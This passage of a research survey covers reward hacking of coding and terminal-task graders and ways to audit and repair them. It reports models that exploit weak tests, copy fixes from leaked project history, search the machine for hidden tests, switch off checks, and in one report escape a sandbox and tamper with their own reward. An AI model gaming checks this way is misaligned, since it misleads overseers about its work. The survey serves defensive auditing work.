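A repair can also make a grader reject honest solutions. For KernelBench, the researchers saved time by checking each repair against a single reference solution instead of using a model as solver. The reference never called the standard function for loading custom code, so it still passed after a repair had blocked that function. The final grader stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. The researchers had to ask the fixer to relax the strictest repairs. The grader then accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts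 and still stopped the attacks. On Terminal-Bench, where a model did act as solver, the repaired graders accepted 65% of honest attempts, down from 76%. Attack success is therefore a poor measure of a repair unless the tester also reports how many honest attempts still pass.

### How much repeated repair helps

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues published a stronger version of the loop and tested it on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Their system first moves the grader to a separate sandbox and copies over only the files needed for scoring, so a model can no longer tamper directly with the programs the grader relies on. A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then attacks and repairs the grader for up to 15 rounds.

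Each repair must pass three checks. A reviewer looks for weakened tests, the system replays honest solutions from earlier runs, and a solver attempts the task from scratch. The new attempt can catch mistakes that the replay misses. On one task, the repaired grader accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new honest one, because it no longer received a file that only the new solution used.

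The researchers then had stronger models attack the graders. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 as percentages of individual attempts.

| Type of attempt | Original grader | After separation | After repeated repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without help | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Attack with a list of known exploits | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Attack with the grader's source code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
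| Honest attempt | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |

Separation alone accounts for most of the improvement against attackers without help. With separation, attackers given the list of known exploits did worse than those without it, probably because most of the listed tricks no longer worked. But separation did little against an attacker that could read the grader. Repeated repair helped more against that attacker, which still succeeded 63.1% of the time. With three attempts per task, Opus 5 hacked 71.6% of the tasks at least once.

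Neither 12.1% nor 63.1% is a forecast for a training run. The lower figure is closer to training in one respect, because a policy in training usually can't read the grader. But the policy also gets far more than three attempts, and each reward gives it information about what works. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the repaired graders.

To find out whether repetition matters, they also tried a single large repair. They collected up to 15 successful attacks on the separated grader and had the fixer address them all at once. With the same three checks in place, Opus 5 still hacked the repaired grader in 83.3% of attempts when it had the source code, compared with 63.1% after repeated repair. Without the checks, the hack rate after the single repair fell to 72.5%, but the graders accepted only 83.0% of honest attempts. The two methods didn't have equal budgets, since repeated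 repair cost about $1.45 per task and the single repair $0.24, but both are cheap compared with a training run.

Repetition helps because a repair can introduce a new weakness. On a task about the astronomy library Astropy, both the single and the repeated repair added tests that relied on a comparison function submitted code could tamper with. The single repair kept that function. In the repeated version, the next attacker exploited the function and the fixer replaced it. When Opus 5 later attacked both graders with access to the source code, it succeeded in all three attempts against the single repair and in none of three against the repeated one.

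Later rounds help less than early ones. Opus 5's success rate with the source code was 96.1% before the first round, 76.8% after two rounds, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. More rounds would probably lower the rate a little further, but it shows no sign of heading for zero.

The cycle resembles continuous fuzzing, in which a service such as OSS-Fuzz keeps testing a project as its code changes. Zhong and colleagues want benchmark maintainers to adopt attack and repair as a regular step rather than a response to scandals. This is harder than fuzzing an image viewer because a language model has to judge whether a passing attempt was a hack. Grader repairs also risk blocking honest solutions often enough that the loop needs a solver to check them. Old mistakes can also return, as in any shared codebase. In the KernelBench run, where fixers shared their repairs across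 tasks, one fixer noticed that a repair was blocking honest solutions and narrowed it, but later rounds copied the broad version back from the shared pool.

### Flaws that a patch can't fix

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten benchmarks with a system called BenchJack. Its static analysis uses simple rules to search the grader's code for dangerous patterns, such as running text submitted by the model being graded. A language model acting as an attacker looks for logic errors that the rules miss, then writes an exploit and tests it. BenchJack's exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks.

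The audit listed 219 flaws in eight classes. Some are ordinary bugs, such as a grader that accepts any answer containing the right keywords. Others are design flaws, such as running the model and the grader on the same machine, or relying on test results that the model could have altered. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in the benchmark.

One round of repair stopped nearly all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four. Those four already isolated the model from the grader well, and three rounds of attack and repair brought their share of hackable tasks below 10%. Wang and colleagues argue that the others need a redesign, because changing the grader's code doesn't help if the model can interfere with the machine that runs it. That fits the results of Zeng and colleagues, whose loop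 worked far worse without the separate sandbox.

BenchJack almost completely hacked nine benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, but Zhong and colleagues found hacks for only a minority of Terminal-Bench's tasks. BenchJack can study the benchmark's code and attack the parts that all tasks share. The attackers in the earlier audit saw only the task description, and Bercovich and colleagues describe the resulting exploits as specific to each task. So the percentage of a benchmark that is hackable means little without a description of the attacker.

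A few tasks cannot be fixed even with good isolation. Zhong and colleagues mention one that asks the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. No grader running inside the test container could distinguish the result from an ordinary deletion.

### Do leaky tests harm training?

The case for this auditing depends on the assumption that training on a leaky grader makes the model worse. Rajan's audit of coding benchmarks left that question open. Zhang (2026) tested it experimentally in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* and registered the main analyses in advance.

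Zhang used GRPO to train two groups of models, all starting from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, on the same 250 short Python tasks. Each group had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang rewarded the first group for passing the tests that came with the tasks, about three per task, and the second group for passing a set of automatically generated tests instead, about 105 per task. Zhang then scored both groups on new tasks with the larger kind of test set.

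The group with the stricter tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead. The upper confidence bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand. But during training, the group with the leaky tests received 8.37 points more reward. The leak inflated the training score without measurably harming the model's ability on new tasks.

The wrong passes in this experiment seem to have been ordinary mistakes. The models already made the same mistakes before training, and these didn't become more common during training. Zhang checked one task with many wrong passes and found that all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model wasn't repeating one trick. The mistakes were like the median function that sorts the list and returns the middle element, not like the lookup table. Nothing in GRPO favors such a mistake over a correct solution, either.

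The larger test set also had faults. Zhang examined the 2,821 solutions that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and found that only 48% were clearly wrong. Many of the others failed because of a defective test or an invalid input.

This result weakens the argument that any leaky test suite will spoil a model. Developers still have a good reason to audit, because they can't trust the training reward as a measure of progress. Zhang's audit needed only 16 solutions per task from the untrained model. It measured what share of the solutions that passed the original tests failed the larger set. This share predicted which tasks would produce wrong passes during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Just 18 of the 250 test suites accounted for about half of the wrong passes, so a developer could repair those first.

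Zhang's models were small and the tasks short, and other experiments have found much more harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic using graders with deliberate errors built in. When the grader rejected some correct answers, training only took longer. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but their accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was "python", they learned to write code followed by made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The rate of wrong passes at the start did not predict these outcomes, and training could collapse even when that rate was very low.

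In the arithmetic experiment, a single habit earned the reward on every task, whereas in Zhang's, each wrong answer that passed was specific to its task, so there was no general habit to learn. If this explains the studies' different results, an audit should record how many tasks an exploit works on and how easy it is to learn, as well as how many wrong answers pass. On that basis, the benchmark-wide flaws that BenchJack found are more worrying than a much longer list of weak tests.

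Evidence from Anthropic's own training runs also supports auditing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring and flagged over 10% of them for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. The company also trained a large model on 80 real environments it knew were hackable. In simulated tests, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than the same model before this training, and more than several of the company's public models.

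The experiment used only hackable environments, so we can't tell from it how much harm a few of them would do in a normal mix. Zhang measured harm only as lower scores on coding tasks, but in this experiment, as in the 2025 one by MacDiarmid and colleagues, the harm went further. Finding the flaws was only part of Anthropic's problem, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

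### Answers left in the environment

A grader can work perfectly and still reward a model that hasn't done the task. Many coding tasks come from the history of real software projects. The task developer takes a copy of a project from just before somebody fixed a bug, and asks the model to write the fix. If the copy still contains the project's later history, the model can look up the real fix there.

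Fuzzing the grader can't uncover that a fix was copied. The code is correct and the grader is right to accept it, so in Ray's notation *A(c)* and *T(c)* are both 1. Comparing the fix with the reference solution wouldn't help either, because the two would match exactly. The flaw is in what the model could read while it worked, so the tester has to examine the environment.

Such leaks have distorted published results. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on the benchmark SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the project history.

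An attacker working inside the environment can find leaks of this kind, and Zhong and colleagues list unguarded answer files among the recurring exploits. A developer can also plant leaks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds hidden solutions and readable tests to 89 terminal tasks so that researchers can reliably measure when a model uses them. This method detects only the planted leaks, much as Ray's mutations target only chosen bugs.

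Removing a leak doesn't necessarily stop a model from looking for one. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui had deleted the later history, blocked the network and made the files read-only. Each model had three attempts at planning a fix for each task.

Gui sorted the searches for an answer into three classes of increasing severity. In the mildest, a model looks for later versions of the project through its ordinary version history. In the next, it searches the version-control system's internal storage for deleted material. In the most serious, it leaves the project and searches the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Models typically began with honest work and started searching when they got stuck. Nearly all of them searched at some point, and they tended to search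 more on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Its only flagged behaviour was inspecting installed packages on a task about a broken build, which Gui considers normal engineering.

Gui believes that the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, since a model that found fixes this way during training would have earned full reward. But Gui could study only the finished models, not their training, so the experiment can't separate this explanation from others. Some of the flagged searches may also have been innocent, because a programmer who is stuck might look through the installed libraries.

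## Deciding that a passing solution is wrong

When a fuzzer crashes an image viewer, the crash shows that something went wrong. A wrong solution that passes its tests gives no such sign, so to catch it, a tester has to know what the solution should have done. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Running a program on a new input is easy, but working out whether the output is right can take as much effort as writing the program.

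*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* points out that researchers usually infer reward hacking from later evaluations, because the true reward for an individual response is unavailable. The paper instead uses a task where a program can score every response exactly. A grader that looked only at the final outcome did no better than chance at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, as judged by that program. Few tasks allow an exact check, so testers need substitutes.

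### Repairs that passed their tests

Researchers in automated program repair found incorrect programs that passed their tests long before language models wrote code. A repair system takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and tries changes until all the tests pass. The best known was GenProg, which once got a sorting program to pass its tests by making it return an empty list. Its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs.

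Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55 supposed repairs, no patch gave the right output even on the tests' own inputs. Some tests had checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which usually means it finished normally. Of the 110 GenProg patches that did give the right output on the tests' inputs, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Deleting a feature that causes a failure can pass the tests if they barely use that feature. The team also built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

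Qi and colleagues had tests that exposed all the wrong patches. When they reran GenProg with these tests added, it produced no patches. The stronger tests eliminated the wrong patches but did not help GenProg find correct ones, possibly because most of the correct patches required changes it could not make.

In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the problem with a second set of tests. They used 998 faulty programs by students in a first programming course, including attempts to find the median of three numbers. Each assignment had one set of tests from the instructor and another that a tool had generated from a reference solution. GenProg repaired the programs using the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran the generated tests on the repaired programs. The median patch passed all of the instructor's tests and 75% of the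 generated ones. The students' own fixes had the same weakness, and the repair tools did no worse than the students.

Researchers call such patches overfitted, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a later study of C programs in which 73% to 81% of patches were overfitted.

Generating more tests can catch some wrong solutions, but each test needs an expected answer as well as an input. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, 2018) found that generated tests helped against patches that broke something that used to work, but hardly helped against patches that fixed only part of the bug. It attributes this to the oracle problem, the difficulty of knowing what the correct answer should be. The old program can supply the expected answer where it worked, but its answers are wrong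 in the part that needs fixing.

The choice of test inputs matters too. *Program Repair* (2022), a survey, explains that ordinary test generators aim for coverage and have no information about what the patch does. Newer methods look for inputs that make the patched program follow a different path from the original.

This also happens with language models. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, used language-model systems to write a patch and a test for each of 449 real problems in Python projects. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the project's hidden tests. With GPT-4o, the failure rate among patches that passed the generated test was 33.0%.

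The researchers then let Claude revise the patches that had failed the generated test. Another 22 passed, and 14 of those failed the hidden tests. A high error rate is unsurprising, because Claude had already failed these problems once. But when the researchers hid the generated test and revealed only whether a patch had passed, 8 of 14 newly passing patches were still wrong. A policy in training gets much the same information from its reward.

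### Comparing with a reference solution

Ray used differential testing to compare a buggy grader with a strict one. A tester can also use it to compare a submitted solution with a reference solution, such as this one for the median task:

```python
def reference(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[n // 2]
    return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

On the list [2, 1, 3], the reference returns 2 and the lookup table returns 0. On [1, 2, 3, 4], the reference returns 2.5, while the function that sorts the list and takes the middle element returns 3. Neither comparison requires anyone to work out a median by hand.

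The reference solution crashes on an empty list, while another might return nothing, or 0. The task description doesn't mention empty lists, so this disagreement doesn't show that either solution is wrong. A reference solution includes many such incidental choices, and differential testing flags solutions that differ on any of them.

### Changing what should not matter

Metamorphic testing needs no reference solution. The tester changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, then checks the output for that effect. For instance, reordering a list should not change its median. If a lookup table returns 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 0 for [1, 2, 3], at least one answer must be wrong.

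The sort-and-take-the-middle function passes that check but fails another. Negating every number in a list should also negate the median, yet the function returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and −2 for [−1, −2, −3, −4]. This exposes the bug even if the tester doesn't know that the first list's median is 2.5.

A solution can also be consistently wrong. A function that returns the mean satisfies both rules and a third one, that adding 10 to every number should add 10 to the result. The grader's ordinary tests catch this mistake, because the mean of [5, 9, 1, 4, 8] is 5.4.

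Helff, Delfosse and colleagues used a check of this kind on logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026). Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual grader checks whether the rule gives the right label for every train in the puzzle. A model can satisfy it by listing the answers, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound", which is another lookup table.

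Their method, isomorphic perturbation testing, renames the trains and cars, leaves their colours and other properties unchanged, and grades the same answer on the renamed puzzle. A general rule still works, but a list of names fails because the names no longer exist. An answer that passes the original puzzle and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The method also caught some disguised lists, including one from GPT-5 that looked like a general rule but had conditions that named one specific car after another.

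GPT-5 produced 4 shortcuts on 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini produced more than 80 at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-5 nano produced 368. Models trained without verifiable rewards produced none. Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, but two of the three Olmo models in the test, which had such training, also produced none. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the GPT-5 models, so the researchers had to presume that it used verifiable rewards.

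Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the usual grader and the other by the grader with renaming. For the first copy, the two graders' scores separated at around step 250, and by the end the usual grader's score was about 3.5 points higher on a ten-point scale. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

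So a metamorphic check can also serve as part of the grader, at least for this kind of task, but it blocks only the shortcuts that depend on names. A rule that identified each train by its exact combination of colours and lengths would still pass after the renaming, even though it too would amount to a list of answers.

### Breaking a correct program on purpose

Mutation testing examines the tests themselves. The tester makes a small change to a correct program and runs the tests on the changed version, called a "mutant". If they all pass, the tests don't check the behaviour that the change affected.

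Suppose the tester replaces `sorted(xs)` in the reference solution with `list(xs)`. The function no longer sorts, so it returns 1 for [3, 1, 2] and fails the grader's first test. Another mutant replaces the last line with `return s[n // 2]`, which removes the averaging. This mutant survives all three tests, which shows that they are missing a list with an even number of elements. This method needs no attacker and no submitted solution. But not every surviving mutant reveals a missing test. Changing `n % 2 == 1` to `n % 2 != 0` has no effect on the results, so no test could reject it. Small changes to a correct program are also unlikely to produce anything like the lookup table.

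Rajan applied the idea to Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark whose graders check scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. Rajan altered the reference solution's output files, rather than a program, by scaling numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing values with "not a number". Rajan then ran the real grader on each of 780 altered outputs.

Of the 40 graders in this test, 35 rejected everything that was clearly wrong. One of the other five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward to a table whose other results were "not a number". Another accepted a map after Rajan had multiplied all its values by 1.34. Whether that is too lenient depends on how much error a specialist would tolerate from the method, so the oracle problem remains.

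Language models that attacked the same benchmark had missed all five weaknesses. One attacking agent had up to an hour per task, and its attacks failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Attackers look for an easy way to pass, while mutation can reveal tolerances that are too wide or fields that the grader never reads.

### An audit that runs every exploit

The audits of terminal tasks in the previous section used language models to decide whether a passing attempt was a hack. Rajan's audit of coding tasks (November 2026 version) checks as much as possible by running code. It covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems screened by professional developers. Each task includes the fix that the project adopted as the reference solution.

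The attacker receives the problem description, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution. It proposes up to three patches that are meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. For each patch that passes, the audit compares its text with the reference, ignoring differences such as spacing. If they differ, a language model writes a script that runs both versions on 6 to 12 inputs. The model also marks which inputs the problem description mentions. A patch counts as an exploit if it passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference on at least one input.

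Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%. One of its patches changed the program's behaviour only when it detected that either of two test functions was running. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 57.8% of the tasks on average over three runs. The table shows the percentage of the 49 tasks with exploits, by attacker and by which differences count.

| Attacker | Any difference from the reference | Difference on an input from the problem description |
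|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8 | 21.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0 | 10.2 |

The last row is closest to training, because a policy normally can't see the reference solution. Of the 91 passing "exploits" from this row's attacker, 28 (31%) were the correct fix, and the attacker had named one of them "minimal true fix". An audit that counted every passing attack as a hack would have wrongly included all 28. When a bug needs only a small change, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one, although Sonnet 5.5 may also have remembered some fixes from its training data.

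Weak tests should raise models' scores, so Rajan also looked at 134 public sets of results. Models' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked than on other tasks of the same difficulty. But an attacker can only hack a task whose tests it can pass, and such tasks are easier for every model. The gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, when Rajan instead grouped together all the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass, hacked or not. A modest effect of the weak tests remained when Rajan combined the three attack runs.

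### Repair tests that reject the right answer

Once an audit has an exploit, the next step is to write a test that blocks it. The reference solution should pass this test and the exploit should fail it, which can be checked by running both. Rajan had a language model write tests for the exploits that Sonnet 4 had found. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, the reference solution failed 65 (61.9%). One of those 65 required a function to decode HTML, although the function is supposed to encode it.

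A language-model judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. Of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked an exploit, 61 could be checked by running the test, and 30 of those were wrong. The judge did somewhat better when the system had already discarded tests that failed on the reference solution, but 16 of 42 verdicts were still wrong. In all 16, the test passed on both the reference solution and the exploit. The judge found that one run had repaired seven of the eight hackable tasks, but only one repair was confirmed when the tests were run.

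The code that checks the graders can also fail without an error message, and the audit's own software had two bugs of this kind. One made some repair runs work on the wrong exploits. Because of the other, the software applied only the parts of a patch that fit and then ran the tests as if the whole patch were in place.

Automatic repair works much better when new tests are judged by running them. In a later, larger run, Rajan accepted a new test only if it passed on the reference solution and failed on the wrong one. The system produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions.

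### Wrong solutions in training data

Those 324 solutions came from the public training set in which Rajan had found the built-in table of answers for a test's random seeds. The set contains 5,016 records of agents at work, and developers used it to train a coding model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers used the tests to choose which records to keep, so the tests served as a reward.

Rajan ran a sample of 873 patches whose text differed from the reference. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the problem description mentions. A language model then reviewed those 169 and judged 60 wrong (6.9% of the sample), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. With a second model's review, the estimate ranges from 6.4%, if both models must judge a patch wrong, to 10.5%, if either is enough. One of the wrong patches removed a login service's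 requirement for a secure connection.

Two other public collections had lower rates, 5.4% in one and 2.3% in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

Current benchmarks also accept wrong solutions. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 23 of 100 tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, whose maintainers had recently spent 404 hours repairing it. It hacked 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, but only 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. One of the Terminal-Bench hacks switched off a proof checker's central check so that the checker accepted a proof.

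### Different from the reference, or wrong?

The obvious objection to Rajan's method is that a solution can differ from the reference and still be right. The median of an empty list is one example. Real projects have many more, such as the order of items in an output or the exact wording of an error message.

The audit's own figures support the objection. In the training data, fewer than one in eight of the patches that differed from the reference were wrong on review. Even among those that differed on an input from the problem description, only about a third were wrong. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the description more closely than the reference did, so the reference was the worse solution. Similarly, when reviewers examined differing patches found by an earlier tool, PatchDiff, they could confirm only 28.6% as incorrect.

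The 57.8% is therefore best read as the share of tasks whose tests leave room for different behaviour. Some of that behaviour is plainly wrong, such as a patch that takes effect only while a particular test is running. But Rajan warns that nobody read Sonnet 5.5's patches to separate the wrong ones from the harmless ones. The 21.8% in the last column is a safer estimate of the share of tasks with a real hack, though the review of the training data suggests it also includes some harmless differences.

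### Witness tests

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to answer this objection by starting from the task description. Their system, TestJack, looks for a "witness test" against each solution that passed a benchmark.

Let *P* be the task description, *Q(P)* the requirements that follow from it, *R* the project's original code, *G* the reference solution and *s* the submitted one. *R[G]* and *R[s]* are the project with each solution applied. A test *t* is a witness against *s* if

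$$t \text{ checks some } q \in Q(P), \qquad t(R[G]) = \text{pass}, \qquad t(R[s]) = \text{fail}.$$

The last two conditions are ordinary differential testing. The first excludes tests of incidental choices, such as what to return for an empty list in the median task. A test on [1, 2, 3, 4] is a witness against the function that sorts the list and takes the middle element, because the description asks for the median.

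The audit of each solution has six steps.

1. Build three copies of the project: one with the submitted solution, one with the reference solution and one with neither. The third copy shows which benchmark tests pass without any fix and so prove nothing.
2. Break the task description into separate requirements and note which ones the benchmark's tests cover.
3. Look for suspicious places in the solution, such as code that no test runs or constants that match expected answers. Mutation testing helps to find behaviour that the tests don't check.
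4. Write a test for each suspected fault and run it on the submitted and reference solutions.
5. Write a report that explains each fault and why the benchmark missed it.
6. Have a second model review the new tests using only the task description as its authority, and reject any test that demands something the description doesn't ask for.

Yao and colleagues applied this procedure to 4,487 passing solutions from five benchmarks and refuted 1,545 (34.4%). The rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, where only 28 solutions had passed.

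One DeepSWE solution had to produce compressed data smaller than a given size. It cut off the end of a valid compressed file, which made the file small enough but unreadable. The benchmark's test checked only the size. In another case, a music server had to store the locations of album covers in its database. The solution never created the column for them, but the only graded test checked whether the server could find the image files.

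Looking at the submitted solutions made a large difference. Yao and colleagues compared TestJack with SWE-ABS, a system that writes extra tests before it sees any submissions. On three benchmarks, SWE-ABS caught only 9.9% of the solutions that TestJack had refuted. The comparison favours TestJack because it treats TestJack's verdicts as correct, but the explanation that reading a solution suggests what to test is convincing. In one DeepSWE task about web cookies, a solution copied each cookie's name and value but lost the setting that restricts the cookie to secure connections. The benchmark tested copying and security separately, and each worked on its own. Few people would think to test them together before reading the code.

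The first condition of the definition is hard to apply when the task description leaves something out. One task asks for a flag that shows whether a log window is "following the end", but doesn't define the flag for a window with automatic scrolling turned off. All 30 solutions in the audit set it to true, while the reference set it to false. If the description doesn't state a requirement and more than half of the models ignore it, TestJack records a flaw in the description and doesn't refute the solutions for ignoring it. Of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, 29 had at least one such requirement. This rule can also excuse a mistake that most models share, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

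TestJack also relies on the reference solution being correct. If the reference misses something the description requires, a fair test of that requirement will fail on the reference, and TestJack will discard the test.

### Why the two audits disagree about DeepSWE

Rajan also examined 1,344 solutions that had passed DeepSWE and judged 12 (0.9%) wrong. Yao and colleagues refuted 1,240 of 2,848 passing solutions (43.5%).

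Some of the gap could come from differences in the tasks and solutions. TestJack examined version 1.0 of the benchmark, while Rajan examined version 1.1, without the tasks that had already been fixed or that the audit had excluded. The solutions also came from different sets of models. But most of the gap probably comes from what each audit did after finding that a solution differed from the reference. Rajan's search initially found that 542 of the 1,344 solutions (40.3%) differed from the reference on a requirement stated in the task, which is close to TestJack's final figure.

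Rajan had two models review the 542 solutions independently, and only 47 were judged wrong by both. A stricter review of those 47 confirmed that 12 were wrong, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. TestJack counts a solution as wrong if it fails even one test that a single reviewing model accepts. A long task has dozens of requirements, and a solution that gets one unusual case wrong counts the same as one that doesn't work at all.

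Rajan's number is deliberately a lower bound, since any doubt counts in the solution's favour. It seems to be too low. Rajan wrote tests for the 12 wrong solutions and ran those tests on every model's passing solutions to the same eight tasks. The tests rejected another 19 solutions that nobody had reviewed.

There is also reason to doubt the 43.5%. Yao and colleagues tried a version of TestJack that audits only a few solutions per task and reuses the resulting tests on the others. It refuted 1,822 of the same 2,848 DeepSWE solutions, including only about 900 of the 1,240 that the full version had refuted. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions. If they are right, many verdicts on this benchmark depend on how a model interprets the description.

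In both audits, running the code can prove that two solutions behave differently, but a language model decides whether the difference matters. That decision is easier to dispute than whether a test blocks an exploit, and running more code cannot correct it. Neither audit had people label a sample of its DeepSWE verdicts. Until someone does, preferably on solutions that both systems have examined, the share of wrong passes on DeepSWE could be close to 1% or many times higher.

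## What a search that finds nothing shows

If a developer attacks a grader 1,000 times without finding a hack, that is some evidence about the grader, but it doesn't show that the grader is safe. Similarly, when a fuzzer runs for a week without a crash, engineers can estimate how much it has missed, as long as it keeps searching in the same way. Training doesn't meet this condition because it changes the policy after every batch, so a hack that was too rare to show up in an audit can become dominant within a few hundred steps.

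### Behaviour that appears only once

Ecologists who catch insects in a rain forest want to know how many species they haven't caught yet. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, treating each test input as a caught insect and the input's behaviour as its species. In an image viewer, for example, two inputs belong to the same species if they take the same path through the code and either both crash or neither does.

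The most informative species are those that have turned up exactly once, known as singletons. If there are many of them, there are probably many more species that haven't turned up at all. The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise:

$$U \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs so far, *f*₁ is the number of singletons, and *U* is the probability that the next input shows new behaviour. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

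To see why it works, let species *i* have probability $p_i$. The probability that the first *n* inputs miss it and the next one reveals it is $p_i(1-p_i)^n$. The probability that it is a singleton is $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Dividing this by *n* gives $p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, which differs from the first probability only by a factor of $(1-p_i)$, and that factor is close to 1 for rare species.

Suppose a tester samples 1,000 solutions to the median task from a finished model and groups them by what they return for 100 random lists. Of these, 940 are correct, 38 always take the middle element, 12 return the mean and 4 crash. Each of the other six behaves differently from every other solution. The estimated chance that the next solution will do something new is therefore 6/1,000, or 0.6%.

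Most new behaviour is harmless, so *U* is an upper bound on what Böhme calls residual risk, the chance that the next input reveals an undiscovered bug. The bound only covers bugs that the tester's sorting can distinguish from correct behaviour. A fix that a model copied from a project's history behaves exactly like one it wrote itself, so it would never count as a new species.

Böhme tested the method on a real campaign in which AFL fuzzed an image library for a week without a crash. After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs and had 447 singletons, which gives a discovery probability of about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it had run 124.8 million inputs and had 95 singletons, so the probability had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. AFL's display gave the opposite impression, because the time since the last new path was 18 minutes at 12 hours but only 31 seconds at 24 hours.

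A related formula for estimating the total number of species, here paths, was less accurate. At 12 hours, it implied a total of about 6,370 paths. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 and the estimated total was 5,408.

These estimates also apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the guarantee covers only attackers who have no more resources than the tester and whose fuzzer is no more efficient than the tester's. A policy in training violates both conditions, since it gets far more attempts than a typical audit and improves during training.

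### When the fuzzer adapts

Counting singletons is misleading when one input can belong to many species, as when each block of code it runs counts as a species. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, therefore count the inputs that contain a singleton instead of the singletons themselves. In one 24-hour run on the font library FreeType, 425 blocks had each appeared in only one input, but 59 inputs accounted for all of them. When the researchers ran as many inputs again as in the first run, 58 reached new code, close to the 59 forecast by counting inputs and far below the 425 forecast by counting blocks.

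That run used a fuzzer without coverage feedback. With feedback, the fuzzer keeps adding seeds, and mutating a new one can make previously rare behaviour common. Past counts then come from a different distribution than future inputs, a problem known as adaptive bias. In Böhme's campaign, AFL was predicted after ten minutes to cover 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute, but it covered 83.3%.

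Lee and Böhme treat such a campaign as a series of shorter ones, each with a fixed set of seeds. One correction counts only behaviour seen since the last new seed. In their tests on eight programs, it underestimated the discovery probability by a factor of about 2,600 on average. Another correction, which makes a separate estimate for each seed, overestimated the probability. That is the safer error, but even their improved version was too high by a factor of about 30.

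### The arithmetic of a clean audit

For hacks, the simplest calculation doesn't need species. If a model hacks with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, *n* attempts are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest *p* that would still give a clean audit at least 5% of the time is
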